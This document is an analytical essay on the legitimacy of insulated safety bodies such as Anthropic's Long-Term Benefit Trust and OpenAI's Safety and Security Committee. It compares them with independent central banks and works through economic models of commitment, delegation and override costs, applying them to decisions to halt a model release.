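# The legitimacy of insulated bodies that act for safety against commercial pressure

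## What an insulated safety body is and what its legitimacy consists of

An insulated body is a group of decision-makers whom the people who lose from its decisions cannot easily remove, pay more or overrule. Independent central banks are the most familiar kind. Governments set them up knowing that they will sometimes raise interest rates at a bad time for the government. A few companies have copied the idea by placing a group, called a "mission guardian", inside or above the business to protect a stated purpose other than profit. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) know of only three firms that have combined profit-seeking investors with guardians whose mission was sharply at odds with those investors' interests from the start. They are the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's and the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic.

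OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the commercial company. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that a 2025 memorandum with California's attorney general lets the SSC require safety changes or a halt to a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) have no financial stake in the company, and they elect and remove four of its seven directors. The trust influences any particular model through those directors.

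Suppose one of these bodies concludes that a finished model is too dangerous to release. The model was expensive to train, customers are waiting for it, and a rival may release something similar within weeks. The body might need only an afternoon to issue an order blocking the release, but the order will stay in force for six months only if the people who lose by it cooperate, or at least don't resist.

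### Who has to comply

Managers run the process that the order interrupts. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal procedure for judging dangerous capabilities, a Safety Advisory Group assesses a model and recommends safeguards, but the chief executive or a designated alternative decides whether to release it, as Stokel-Walker notes. So the committee will often be reacting to a decision management has already prepared, using evidence management has gathered. A manager who wants the model released may be able to get it out without defying anyone, by delivering test results late or interpreting narrowly what counts as a release.

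Staff with shares can also apply pressure more crudely, by leaving. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, calls employees and suppliers "superstakeholders" if they hold large equity stakes and the company cannot function without them. It argues that OpenAI and Anthropic built defences against ordinary shareholders but left this group unchecked. A share sale for OpenAI employees in February 2024 valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier, so a long halt could cost an engineer a fortune, while finding another job would be easy. In November 2023, OpenAI employees helped to reverse the board's dismissal of the chief executive, Sam Altman, by threatening to resign en masse and take jobs offered by Microsoft.

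Investors can withhold further capital or use whatever votes they have. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it described "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's later stock-market prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

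Pressure also comes from the firms that supply computing power, some of which are also shareholders and lenders. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, Google bought about $10 billion of its stock. Broadcom, which supplies computing equipment and offers financing to help pay for it, bought about $1 billion (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic would still owe that money if it stopped a release, and a supplier that began to doubt its revenue could tighten its terms. The pressure is weaker while the company has plenty of cash (Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the offering) and would be strongest in a bad year.

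The state can defeat a safety limit from outside. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had refused to allow all lawful uses of its models, which included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War also designated it a "supply-chain risk". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a district court largely sided with the company in August, a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Anthropic had set these limits itself, without an order from a guardian, but the state could respond to a guardian's order in the same way.

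Rivals do not have to comply with the order, and they can still make it ineffective. Fried and Reiter expect "unguarded" firms to rush to take any profitable opportunity that a guarded firm gives up for its mission. Here, "commercial momentum" means the combined pressure from investors, staff with shares, customers and rivals to keep building and releasing.

### Authority, legitimacy and credibility

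Legal authority, perceived legitimacy and credibility are different things, though people who discuss such bodies often confuse them. Legal authority is the formal right to make a decision under a statute, charter or contract. Perceived legitimacy is the belief among those affected that the body has the right to decide, even when they dislike the decision. Credibility is the expectation that the body will do what it has announced and that its decision will last.

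A body can have any of these without the others. The OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman had the legal authority to do it, but he was back four days later. If a body's decisions are hard enough to reverse, even people who think it has no right to make them will expect them to stand, and it will have credibility with those people. A new committee may have general goodwill while nobody expects it ever to use its powers.

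Even when the law is clear, a body needs people to believe in its legitimacy, because most compliance has to be voluntary. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf argues in *Legitimacy intermediation in the multilevel European polity* (2013) that governments can coerce people or reward them, but a government that relies mainly on either becomes oppressive, ineffective and wasteful. People will follow a rule that suits them whether or not they think it legitimate. Their belief matters when a decision goes against them and evasion is easy, so a body needs more of it as the sacrifice it imposes and the political salience of the issue increase. An order to shelve the company's best model for a year would need a great deal, whereas an order for one more week of testing needs hardly any.

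Scharpf also draws on the earlier theorist David Easton's point that people can support office-holders, the regime that empowers them, or the whole community. An engineer at Anthropic may think the trustees are wrong about a model, and may have a low opinion of them too, but still accept their ruling because she accepts the charter. If they make enough rulings that she finds indefensible, she may stop accepting the charter as well.

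Belief in a body's legitimacy can rest on what Scharpf calls input arguments, about whether those who govern respond to the preferences of the governed, or on output arguments, about whether they serve the common interest. For a safety body, the input question is largely who chose it. Schmidt (2019), in *Is There a Deficit of Throughput Legitimacy in the EU?*, adds "throughput", the quality of the process between input and output, judged by its competence, accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness to consultation. She argues that good results can make up for weak participation, and strong participation for poor results, but even an excellent procedure cannot make up for a lack of either, and a bad one damages both. Her example is the European Commission under Jacques Santer, which resigned in 1999 over charges of nepotism and abusive contracting. The scandal obscured the Commission's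 achievements, such as the enlargement of the EU, and helped opponents argue that the EU was undemocratic.

On this account, AI safety bodies start from a weak position. They have little input legitimacy. Anthropic's board, for example, chose the first trustees, and the existing trustees now choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic. Fried and Reiter call such guardians "agents without principals". Output legitimacy is hard to show, because when no disaster follows a halt, observers can't tell whether the halt prevented one. The remaining source is procedure, which Schmidt thinks is the only one that cannot make a body legitimate by itself.

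This argument may be too quick, since a company is not a state and people join it by contract. The cover pages of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, describe the trust and its power over the board, so investors who bought in the offering had notice of both. Such agreement gives the arrangement some legitimacy in the liberal tradition that Scharpf describes, where power rests on the consent of those affected. But it does not supply the consent of the general public, who bear the risk that the trust exists to limit and have no contract with the company.

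### What insulation is made of

Paul Tucker (2018), a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, defines an independent agency in *Unelected Power* as one insulated from the day-to-day politics of both elected branches of government. He lists three attributes: control over its own policy instruments, job security for its policymakers, and a budget that does not depend on an annual vote. This definition is stricter than common usage. It includes the Federal Reserve but excludes the US Securities and Exchange Commission, because Congress sets the commission's budget every year and so has continuing leverage over it. In *Deconstructing Independent Agencies (and Executive Agencies)*, Datla and Revesz survey American agencies and identify a longer list of features, including a multi-member structure, partisan balance and authority over communication with Congress.

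Inside a company, a safety body's insulation depends on the arrangements for appointment, removal, pay, budget, information and override. A body whose members choose their own successors is well protected against outsiders but answers to fewer people. Long terms protect members from removal. Under the 2023 design, LTBT trustees serve one-year terms, although their fellow trustees vote on the next term. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* doubts that people on such short terms will come to identify strongly with the role.

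The two AI bodies differ most visibly in pay. Anthropic's trustees hold no equity and are paid only for their time. Many directors of OpenAI's foundation also sit on the commercial company's board, where "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits", the tax scholar Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker. The SSC's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board, which is an attempt to address this.

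A safety committee needs its own budget and timely information. Without money for its own experts, it has to rely on the company's, and if it learns of a danger only after a release, it can no longer halt that release.

An override is any act by which others reverse a body's decision, replace its members or abolish it. In Tucker's scheme, as Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* summarises it, nobody else in government can reverse an agency's decisions within its remit, but the legislature can amend or repeal the whole regime, which Tucker regards as essential. So even strong insulation leaves override possible but raises the override cost, which is what those who override the body lose in money, time, votes or reputation. Fried and Reiter make a similar distinction for companies. They call guardians "fully insulated" when investors have no means of dismissing them and "partly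 insulated" when they do, and they class OpenAI's guardians as fully insulated and Anthropic's as partly insulated.

Insulation also reduces legitimacy. Tucker observes that representative democracies survive policy failures because voters can judge the government of the day separately from the system, and can sack the government. They cannot sack an insulated body, so when it makes mistakes they direct their anger at the arrangement itself.

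### Why compare them with central banks

A central bank issues a country's money and steers short-term interest rates, which affect mortgages and business loans. When prices rise too fast, it raises rates so that households and firms borrow and spend less. Money and Banking's *A Primer on Central Bank Independence* (2015) warns that the commitment behind this policy will at times be "highly unpopular". Mortgage payments rise soon and some people lose their jobs, while the benefit, lower inflation, comes later and is spread over everyone. Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, listed "the ability to be unpopular when circumstances require" among the qualities a central banker needs.

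Reducing inflation lowers output even when the central bank is credible. *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* (Debelle and Fischer, 1994) compares the Federal Reserve with the German Bundesbank, which then had perhaps the strongest reputation of any central bank. Germany lost output worth about 21% of GDP to bring inflation down by about 6 percentage points in the 1980s. The United States lost about 16% for a fall of nearly 9 points.

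The same paper distinguishes goal independence from instrument independence, a distinction that applies well beyond banking. A body with goal independence chooses its own final aims, while one with instrument independence chooses only the means to aims that someone else has set. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand had full instrument independence but no goal independence, because its contract with the government described its goals precisely and left it free to choose how to reach them. A bank ordered to make the money supply grow at a given rate would have neither. In 2017, in the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Central Bank Independence in Retrospect*, Debelle still held that central banks should have instrument independence but not goal independence.

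The AI bodies have something closer to the reverse. The LTBT's purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Others wrote that purpose, but it is so broad that the trustees must largely decide for themselves what it requires. The SSC can halt a model that meets the company's own thresholds, so it can apply its own standard. The SSC also has a strong instrument, since it can delay a model directly, while the LTBT has an indirect one, since it acts by choosing directors.

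Central banks are still the best comparison, because they have spent decades making painful decisions in public and researchers have studied the results. Anthropic's trustees evidently see a likeness, since in 2026 they appointed Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis. In Anthropic's announcement, the trust's chair, Neil Buddy Shah, cited Bernanke's independence and judgment at the Fed as the standard the trustees look for.

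However, mission guardians differ greatly from central banks. A central bank's powers come from public law, which an elected legislature passed and can repeal. A mission guardian's powers come mostly from charters and private agreements, although those of OpenAI's guardian also rest on commitments to state attorneys general. Central banks decide on interest rates several times a year, so one bad decision can be judged as part of a long record. A guardian may order a halt once in a decade and has no such record to be judged by.

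A central bank also has a numerical target. Carolyn Wilkins's *Central Bank Independence* (2026) contrasts monetary policy, where inflation data give frequent feedback, with the other job of many central banks, preventing financial crises. Crisis prevention has multiple, probabilistic objectives, losses may surface years later, and success often means a crisis that did not happen. AI safety plainly resembles crisis prevention. As ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) points out, the public benefit that an AI company promises will likely be much harder to measure than its profits. This resemblance limits the comparison with central banks, because the usual case for their independence rests on monetary policy. Tucker, who defends independent monetary policy, calls bank supervision a "trust us" regime, with vague objectives and secrets that outsiders cannot check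 until a bank has failed, and he considers it inconsistent with democratic values.

Finally, a central bank largely carries out its own decisions. It can raise interest rates by paying commercial banks more on their deposits, and it does not need their agreement. A safety committee that orders a halt, however, depends on the company's managers and engineers to leave the model switched off.

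## Economic models of tying one's hands and of being overruled

A government that sets up an independent central bank gives away a power it would often like to use. The usual economic explanation is that a government can do worse, by its own standards, if it stays free to change its mind. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, because a plan that is best when the government announces it stops being best once people have acted on it. *In Defense of Central Bank Independence against its Enthusiasts* (González-Páramo, 2024) still gives this problem as the basic economic rationale for independence.

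### Plans that stop being best

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, illustrate the problem with a flood plain. The government wants nobody to build houses there, so it announces that it will not pay for flood protection. But once houses are there, building dams and levees is better than letting them flood. People expect this, so they build anyway, and the army engineers then build the dams and levees. Patents raise the same problem. The promise of a monopoly encourages invention, but once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it. If the government cancelled patents for this reason, people would soon invent less.

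Kydland and Prescott stress that the outcome in these examples will be poor even if the government takes full account of the future effects of each decision. By the time it decides about the levees, the houses are already there, so it has no reason to consider how the expectation of levees led people to build houses. A rule that the government cannot drop later, such as a ban on building in the flood plain, would help.

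This was originally an argument for rules, and it does not lead directly to an independent central bank. As Debelle and Fischer point out, a government with a complete rule for monetary policy would need only a technical institute to apply it. The case for an insulated body that uses judgment came later, when economists asked how to keep a promise of low inflation and still respond to unexpected events.

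### The inflation bias, step by step

Kydland and Prescott also applied the idea to inflation, and Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, developed it into a model that later work builds on. A common textbook version starts from a formula for the loss that society suffers in a year:

L = ½[π² + λ(π − πᵉ − k)²]

Here π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expected when they agreed their wages. If inflation is higher than they expected, labour becomes cheaper for firms, so they hire more people and output rises above its normal level by π − πᵉ. The government wants output to be k above normal, because taxes and unemployment benefits keep normal output lower than it would like. The weight λ is how much the government cares about output compared with inflation.

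Suppose the government is free to choose inflation after people have set their wages. It takes πᵉ as fixed and picks the π that makes L smallest. Setting the derivative to zero gives π + λ(π − πᵉ − k) = 0, or

π = λ(πᵉ + k)/(1 + λ).

Let λ = 0.5 and k = 4. If people expect no inflation, the government does best by choosing inflation of 1.33. Its loss is then 2.67, compared with 4 if it had kept inflation at zero. But people can work this out too. If they expect 1.33, the government will choose 1.78, and if they expect 1.78, it will choose 1.93. Expectations settle only where the government's choice matches what people expected. Putting πᵉ = π into the formula gives π = λk, which is 2.

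At that point the 2 points of inflation surprise nobody, so output stays at its normal level and the loss is ½[2² + 0.5 × 4²] = 6. If the government could bind itself to zero inflation, and people knew that it had, output would be the same but the loss would be ½[0 + 0.5 × 4²] = 4.

Suddenly switching to zero inflation doesn't help the government either. If people expect inflation of 2 and the government delivers zero, wages are too high, output falls 2 below normal, and the loss rises to 9. A tough policy helps only if people expect it beforehand, which is why credibility matters so much in this literature.

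The size of the bias, λk, depends on how far normal output falls short of what the government wants. In *Monetary Policy without Commitment*, Afrouzi, Halac and colleagues find a related effect in a more detailed modern model. When a labour-market distortion permanently worsens, inflation overshoots before settling at a higher long-run level.

Governments may be tempted to create surprise inflation to shrink the real value of their debt, as well as to raise output. Barro and Gordon calculate that with about $1 trillion of US public debt in 1981, one extra percentage point of surprise inflation was worth about $10 billion to the government.

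They then ask whether the fear of losing its reputation could make a government keep its word without a binding rule. In their model, people trust the government until it surprises them, and then expect the higher, discretionary inflation rate for one period. With the numbers above, breaking a promise of zero inflation lowers the government's loss by 1.33 now (from 4 to 2.67) and raises it by 2 in the next period (from 4 to 6). The government keeps the promise if it values next period's losses at two-thirds or more of today's. In their own version, however, Barro and Gordon assume that every extra point of surprise inflation is worth as much as the last, which makes the gain and the punishment equal. Because the punishment comes later, the government always breaks a promise of zero inflation, and reputation can support only a promise of somewhat higher inflation.

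Reputation helps even less when decisions are rare. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a loss ten years away is weighted at 61%, below the two-thirds needed here. A mission guardian that may have to order a halt once in a decade is in roughly this position.

### A banker who dislikes inflation more than society does

In reality, shocks hit the economy after people have set their wages, as when oil prices jump and output falls. If s is the size of the shock, the last term of the loss becomes λ(π − πᵉ − k − s)². Some extra inflation would now soften the fall in output, but a strict promise of zero inflation rules it out.

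Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed appointing a central banker who cares more about inflation than society does. If her weight on output is 0.1 and society's is 0.5, average inflation falls from 2 to 0.4, because the inflation bias is 0.1 × 4 instead of 0.5 × 4. But she does less to protect output when a shock hits. For each point of shock, a banker with society's preferences would let inflation rise by 0.33 points and output fall by 0.67, while Rogoff's banker lets inflation rise by 0.09 and output fall by 0.91.

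A banker who cares only about inflation removes the bias completely but never responds to shocks, so appointing one is a mistake if shocks are large. Rogoff showed that the ideal banker gives inflation a large but finite weight, and Debelle and Fischer conclude that a central bank can be too independent for society's good.

### Paying the banker, and McCallum's objection

*Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers* (Walsh, 1995) describes a way to avoid Rogoff's trade-off, at least in theory. The government hires a banker who shares society's preferences and ties her pay to actual inflation. In the example, she loses the equivalent of 2 units for each point of inflation, which equals λk. This penalty removes her reason to inflate in an ordinary year and leaves her response to shocks unchanged. The table compares the arrangements for shocks with a standard deviation of 4.

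| Who sets inflation | Average inflation | Society's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| A government free to choose each year | 2.0 | 8.67 |
| Rogoff's banker (weight on output 0.1) | 0.4 | 7.45 |
| A banker who cares only about inflation | 0 | 8.00 |
| A banker under Walsh's contract | 0 | 6.67 |

Walsh (1995), in *Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability*, notes that a threat to dismiss the central banker if inflation passes a critical value can have the same effect as a bonus. He reads New Zealand's agreement with its central bank governor as a contract of this kind. It defined price stability as inflation of 0–2% and allowed exceptions for events such as a natural disaster or an outbreak of livestock disease. The governor could be dismissed for missing the target.

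All this requires a measurable result, and a safety body has no equivalent of the inflation rate. Walsh adds that where a job has several objectives, one would expect pay to depend only weakly on results. Anthropic pays its trustees only for their time, which is consistent with that but gives them no particular financial reason to get a hard decision right.

The economist Bennett McCallum attacked the whole approach in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995). He first argued that a central bank without a binding commitment can keep average inflation low and still respond to the business cycle, because there is no necessary tradeoff between the two. *Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees* (Mihov and Sibert 2002) reports his view that some central bankers know it is futile to try to surprise people with inflation and therefore don't try. If so, choosing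 the right central bankers may matter more than designing the right contract for them.

His second objection has more force against insulated bodies in general. A contract between the government and the bank only moves the temptation to inflate, because a government that would have broken its promise of low inflation can also rewrite the contract or fail to enforce it. Mihov and Sibert suggest that this may be why real examples of Walsh's contracts are hard to find.

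Walsh replies that institutions are usually harder to change than policies. A law may need a supermajority to amend, and even a requirement to announce changes publicly means that a government suffers political damage for making them. Giordani and Spagnolo (2001), in *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence*, develop this into a direct answer to McCallum. They argue that political institutions can slow the rewriting of a contract, reduce the gains from it, or prevent it, and they cite the European Central Bank as an example of credible delegation.

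Delay is another possible obstacle. *Institutions for Monetary Stability* proposes that politicians choose a board of trustees for long terms and that the trustees choose the people who set policy. A government that wanted easier money would have to wait for the trustees' terms to end. Anthropic's trust has the same two layers, but its trustees do not serve long terms.

These replies work, but they depend on accepting much of McCallum's argument. Delegation helps only to the extent that undoing it is slow or expensive. If the owners could amend the charter in an afternoon, they would face almost the same temptation as before.

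### When the government can overrule the bank

Susanne Lohmann's 1992 model makes the cost of undoing delegation part of the design. The government appoints a banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, as Rogoff recommended, but keeps the right to overrule her if it pays a fixed cost, c. Events then follow a set order:

1. The government chooses the banker and sets the override cost.
2. People form their expectations and agree their wages.
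3. The shock arrives, and everyone sees it.
4. The banker sets inflation.
5. The government either accepts her decision or pays c and sets inflation itself.

The banker can predict what the government will do in the last step. With λ = 0.5, the government's extra loss from her choice is three-quarters of the squared distance between her inflation rate and the rate it would prefer. It overrules her only if that loss exceeds c.

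Suppose c is 3, the banker's weight on output is 0.1, and people expect inflation of 0.5. In a year without a shock, the government would like inflation of 1.5 and the banker chooses 0.4. Overruling her would gain the government about 0.9, which is less than c, so it leaves her alone. In a year with a severe shock of 12, the government wants 5.5 and the banker wants 1.5. If she insisted on 1.5, the government would gain 12 by overruling her, so it would do so. She therefore raises inflation to 3.5. At that rate, the government would gain exactly 3 by overruling her, which is equal to c, so it accepts her choice.

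In equilibrium the government never overrules the banker. She sets the policy she prefers for shocks of up to 3.75, and for larger ones she concedes just enough to avoid being overruled. Debelle and Fischer describe the result as a non-linear rule in which the bank responds proportionately more to large disturbances than to small ones.

If overruling cost nothing, the bank would have to do what the government wanted, and if the cost were infinite, the model would reduce to Rogoff's. Lohmann showed that a government that can choose both the banker's preferences and the override cost does better with partial insulation than with either extreme.

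Mihov and Sibert doubt that a real government could manage this. It would have to set the banker's preferences and the override cost precisely, and people would have to believe that it would step in during a crisis and only then. Britain's Treasury, for example, may instruct the Bank of England in "extreme economic circumstances", but nobody can say exactly what those are, and an opportunistic government might claim that an ordinary recession qualifies.

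Such doubts weaken the bank before anyone uses the power. If people in the example expected inflation of 2 instead of 0.5, the banker would have to start making concessions at a shock of 2.25.

Mihov and Sibert's alternative is a committee whose members serve overlapping terms and whose true preferences the public does not know. A newcomer who would like to inflate has a reason to vote for low inflation at first, to look tough. When a shock is large enough, responding to it matters more than keeping that reputation. The committee therefore behaves somewhat like Lohmann's bank, tough in normal times and flexible in a crisis, without giving the government a power to intervene that it could misuse.

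### A model release as an illustration

The same reasoning can describe a guardian that refuses to let a company release an AI model. In an invented example, release is worth 10 to the owners and has an expected harm of 15. The owners would bear 3 of that harm, through lawsuits and lost business, and outsiders would bear 12. If we ignore any benefit to customers beyond what they pay, release makes the world worse off by 5, so the guardian is right to refuse.

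The owners see a gain of 10 − 3 = 7. If overruling the guardian costs them less than 7, they will do it. More generally, a refusal holds only if

override cost > value of release to the owners − harm the owners bear.

This inequality does not include the 12 units of harm to outsiders. That harm is the reason for the guardian's decision, but it does not help keep the decision in force unless someone turns it into a loss for the owners, for example through a court case, a regulator's penalty or the resignation of staff who care about the harm.

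Suppose the override cost is 5. The owners would reverse a flat refusal, so a guardian who understood this might instead approve a restricted release to selected customers. If that release is worth 2.6 to the owners and has an expected harm of 3, of which they bear 0.6, their net gain is 2. A full release would bring them 5 more, which just covers the cost of overruling the guardian, so they accept the restricted one. The world is then worse off by 0.4, compared with 5 under a full release.

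An outsider would see that nobody had ever overruled the guardian, but would not know whether the guardian was strong enough to get its way or had learned to ask only for what the owners would tolerate. Telling the two apart would require knowing what the guardian had wanted before it started to compromise.

### How far the analogy holds

Some of the pressure on an AI company does resemble the pressure in the flood plain example. Its founders can promise to stop if a model proves dangerous. If nobody fully believes them, customers plan products around the next model, suppliers build data centres for it, and employees accept shares as pay. By the time the founders have to decide, a halt is very expensive, partly because everyone assumed it would not happen. If they had taken the promise seriously, they would have staked less on the next model. A guardian who made the promise believable could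 therefore help even the owners.

But much of the problem is harm to outsiders, not time inconsistency. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, observes that it is easy to see why people complain about a government when citizens have conflicting goals. Kydland and Prescott's result surprised economists because the trouble arises even in a society of identical households. The owners in the release example are not time-inconsistent. They want to release the model when they start training it and still want to afterwards, so they have no reason to tie their hands against their own later choices.

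The models therefore explain why a government might accept an independent central bank, but they give much less reason to expect investors to accept a guardian. When the problem is harm to others, making the owners pay for it is a more direct remedy. If the law made them bear 10 of the 15 units of harm, they would gain nothing from release, so the refusal would hold with hardly any insulation.

The two cases also differ in who holds the override. Lohmann's government has society's preferences, so the bank usually has good reason to bend when the government threatens to step in. A company's owners respond to their own gains and losses. If a change in the market raised the value of release from 10 to 14, their gain from overruling would rise from 7 to 11, and an override cost of 8 would no longer deter them. If the expected harm rose from 15 to 40, but the company could not pay for more than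 3 of it, their gain would still be 7. The guardian would therefore have to give way when commercial pressure was greatest, whether or not the case for release had improved.

The override cost should not be as high as possible, because the guardian may misjudge the risk. Suppose the true expected harm is 5, of which the owners bear 1. The refusal then leaves the world worse off by 5, and the owners would gain 9 by reversing it. An override cost of 8 would let them correct this mistake and would still protect the justified refusal, where they would gain only 7. But it would not protect the world from a model worth 12 to the owners with an expected harm of 15, because they would gain 9 there too. The owners' eagerness to overrule is some evidence that a model is safe, but only to the extent that they understand the risk and bear it themselves.

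Rogoff's trade-off also applies to guardians. A guardian who cares more about safety than the public does can offset the owners' bias, but will sometimes block a model whose benefits are worth the risk. Letting the guardian define its own task may make this worse. Walsh showed that a central banker who could choose her own measure of success would give no weight to unemployment, however much society cared about it. The AI bodies have a similar freedom because their purposes are broad. Walsh also expected that a central bank that always pursued only price stability would probably lose its independence.

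## Arguments about when an unelected body may overrule others

In economic models, the case for an insulated body is the losses it prevents. Paul Tucker, in an essay for The Regulatory Review, *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, warns that this reasoning would justify too much delegation. Governments have trouble keeping promises in almost every field, so if that were reason enough to delegate, they could hand nearly everything to agencies like the Federal Reserve. He also rejects the most common defence of technocrats, that they know more than politicians, because experts can publish their advice and leave the decision to someone voters can remove.

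Tucker proposes conditions that a body should meet before it gets insulated power. He wrote them for public agencies, but most of the reasons behind them apply to anyone who overrules other people without facing an election.

### Tucker's conditions

The legislature should be able to specify the goal, and outsiders should be able to monitor whether it is met. Tucker relies on officials' reputations to keep them to their task, and officials cannot earn a reputation for meeting a goal that nobody can identify. A precise goal also limits what politicians can achieve by appointing allies. An appointee cannot easily reinterpret a 2% inflation target, whereas the US communications regulator's duty to serve "the public convenience, interest, or necessity" leaves room for almost any policy. If there are several goals, the legislature should rank them, because otherwise the agency will decide the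 trade-offs itself.

Public preferences about an insulated agency's goal should be reasonably settled. Hardly anyone campaigns for volatile inflation or more financial crises, so an agency that prevents them does what most people want. Americans disagree deeply about environmental policy, so an insulated agency in that field would impose one side's view on the other.

There should also be a real problem of commitment. A politician seeking re-election gains by pleasing people now, while an official with a secure job may care more about what her profession and the public will think of her record. This works only if society can give or withhold esteem. Tucker adds that people should be confident the agency's instruments will work, and that a community of outside experts should be able to check its performance.

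Even then, the agency should not make big choices about who gains and who loses, or about society's basic values. These choices belong to people whom the losers can vote out. Tucker admits that no clean line separates politics from administration, and that only politics can settle where to draw one. This is one reason he wants a wide public debate before any delegation.

The remaining rules concern how the body works. According to the full list that Money and Banking reprints, a committee of equals should decide by vote, and its members should serve long, staggered terms and owe their appointments to more than one politician. The agency should publish operating principles that explain how it will use its discretion, so that it treats like cases alike and people can criticise it when it doesn't. Politicians should be able to override the agency only if the statute allows it, and they should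 have to do so openly. Tucker wants politicians to object publicly and explicitly when they think an agency is failing, which makes it harder for them to present private pressure as accountability.

Emergencies need rules written in advance, because an agency in a crisis is tempted to use its powers in ways that no legislator foresaw. Tucker argues that the agency should consult elected representatives before taking a legal step that nobody contemplated, and that only elected politicians should be able to extend its powers. He thinks the European Central Bank should have consulted elected representatives in this way.

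Few agencies meet Tucker's standards. He faults the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau for its vague objectives and for giving too much power to a single director. He also expects officials to refuse powers they should not have. In *Monetary Independence and the Separation of Powers*, he recalls that after the 2007–09 crisis the Bank of England urged the government and parliament not to give it certain powers and to put extra limits on some of the new ones.

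### The democratic case against technocrats

Many critics think that even central banks, which have the strongest claim to independence, make political choices. *Stiglitz slams ‘unconscionable’ central bank independence* (Central Banking, 2013) reports a speech in which the economist Joseph Stiglitz attacked the Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank for their cheap loans to commercial banks. He called the loans in effect a gift worth tens of billions of dollars. A legislature would have had to vote to give banks that much.

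Tucker accepts much of this. He would bar central banks from supporting fundamentally bankrupt firms and from steering credit towards particular borrowers. But ordinary interest-rate decisions also move money between savers and borrowers, and his conditions allow that as a side effect of pursuing the goal. It takes judgment to decide when a side effect is large enough to count as a "big choice", and a critic who sets the threshold lower than Tucker does is not obviously wrong.

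Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, raised a different objection with Tucker in 2017. He argued that independence was meant to stop governments from creating too much inflation, but by then the main problem was too little. Tucker replied that politicians would have found the stimulus after 2008 hard to deliver, because it hurt savers, who vote in large numbers. He added that if politicians had tried it anyway, people would not have trusted them to refrain from inflating away the government's debt. This reply preserves the case for independence, but it depends on a guess about what politicians would have done.

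The charge that central bankers think like financiers is harder to answer with better rules. In *Financial Citizenship*, the anthropologist Annelise Riles describes central bankers as a community apart, whose claim to legitimacy depends on their distance from politicians and the public. They are much closer to finance. Riles reports that they often went to the same universities as leading financiers, meet them at private clubs and class reunions, and come to share assumptions about the economy. A senior Bank of Japan official told her he felt more comfortable with foreign central bankers than with ordinary Japanese people. She thinks most of what looks like favouritism to large banks comes from this culture, and little of it from actual deals.

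If she is right, a ban on bribes or share ownership won't remove the bias. Experts who learned the same theories can also make the same mistakes. Riles cites the historian Liaquat Ahamed's account of the central bankers between the world wars, whose faith in the gold standard kept them from policies that might have prevented the Great Depression.

Even Summers, a defender of the Fed, called it "indefensible" that a member of Goldman Sachs's board was the "public interest" chairman of the New York Fed at the time of the 2008 crisis. But he saw a tension between gaining expertise and avoiding capture, since the people who understand banks best have often worked in them. Riles would keep officials' ties to banks, because central banks get information and cooperation through them, but she wants officials to widen their circle to include many more kinds of people.

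The political theorist Leah Downey (2025) questions why a central bank should be independent of the legislature. She argues that independence cannot just mean using facts and professional judgment, since everyone expects that of education officials too. Politicians' incompetence cannot justify it either, since citizens trust them to declare war, raise taxes and send people to prison. She accepts that there are good reasons to keep the Fed independent of the president and of private finance, but thinks they do not justify independence from Congress, to which the US Constitution gives the power over money. According to the Society of Professional Economists' (2025) review of her book *Our Money*, her main proposal is for government to review the central bank's remit regularly and direct its credit priorities.

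Tucker (2024) argues that an elected assembly should decide taxes, and that a president who controlled the money supply could bypass it by taxing people through surprise inflation. This is an argument against presidential control, which Downey also opposes, but it doesn't settle how often the legislature should intervene, where the two disagree. Tucker wants the legislature to set the goal, watch the results and leave the instruments alone, because a promise that politicians reopen every year has little credibility. Downey would accept less steadiness in exchange for more legislative control.

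Other defenders of central bank independence stress what politicians would do with control of the money supply. Pino (2025), in *Should Politicians Control the Money Supply?*, replies to Downey that every developed country has moved towards independence over time, and for a reason. That is some evidence that governments find independence useful, but this could be partly because it lets them avoid blame. Writing from the left, Guillaume Duval rejects the idea that whoever wins 51% of the vote "possesses all rights" in *Why the Left Must Defend Central Bank Independence* (Social Europe, 2026). He expects any executive in control of the money supply to stoke inflation before elections, which would hurt the poor most. He still wants stronger parliamentary scrutiny of central banks, partly so that they don't mainly serve finance.

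### Putting an AI guardian to the test

Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's safety committee would not meet Tucker's first condition as their missions are currently written. Suppose the trustees oppose a model that would speed up drug discovery but also make cyberattacks cheaper. Whether blocking it benefits humanity depends on how one weighs cures against attacks, what rivals do next, and harms that nobody will observe if the model stays unreleased. Two trustees could therefore vote in opposite ways and both cite the mission in good faith.

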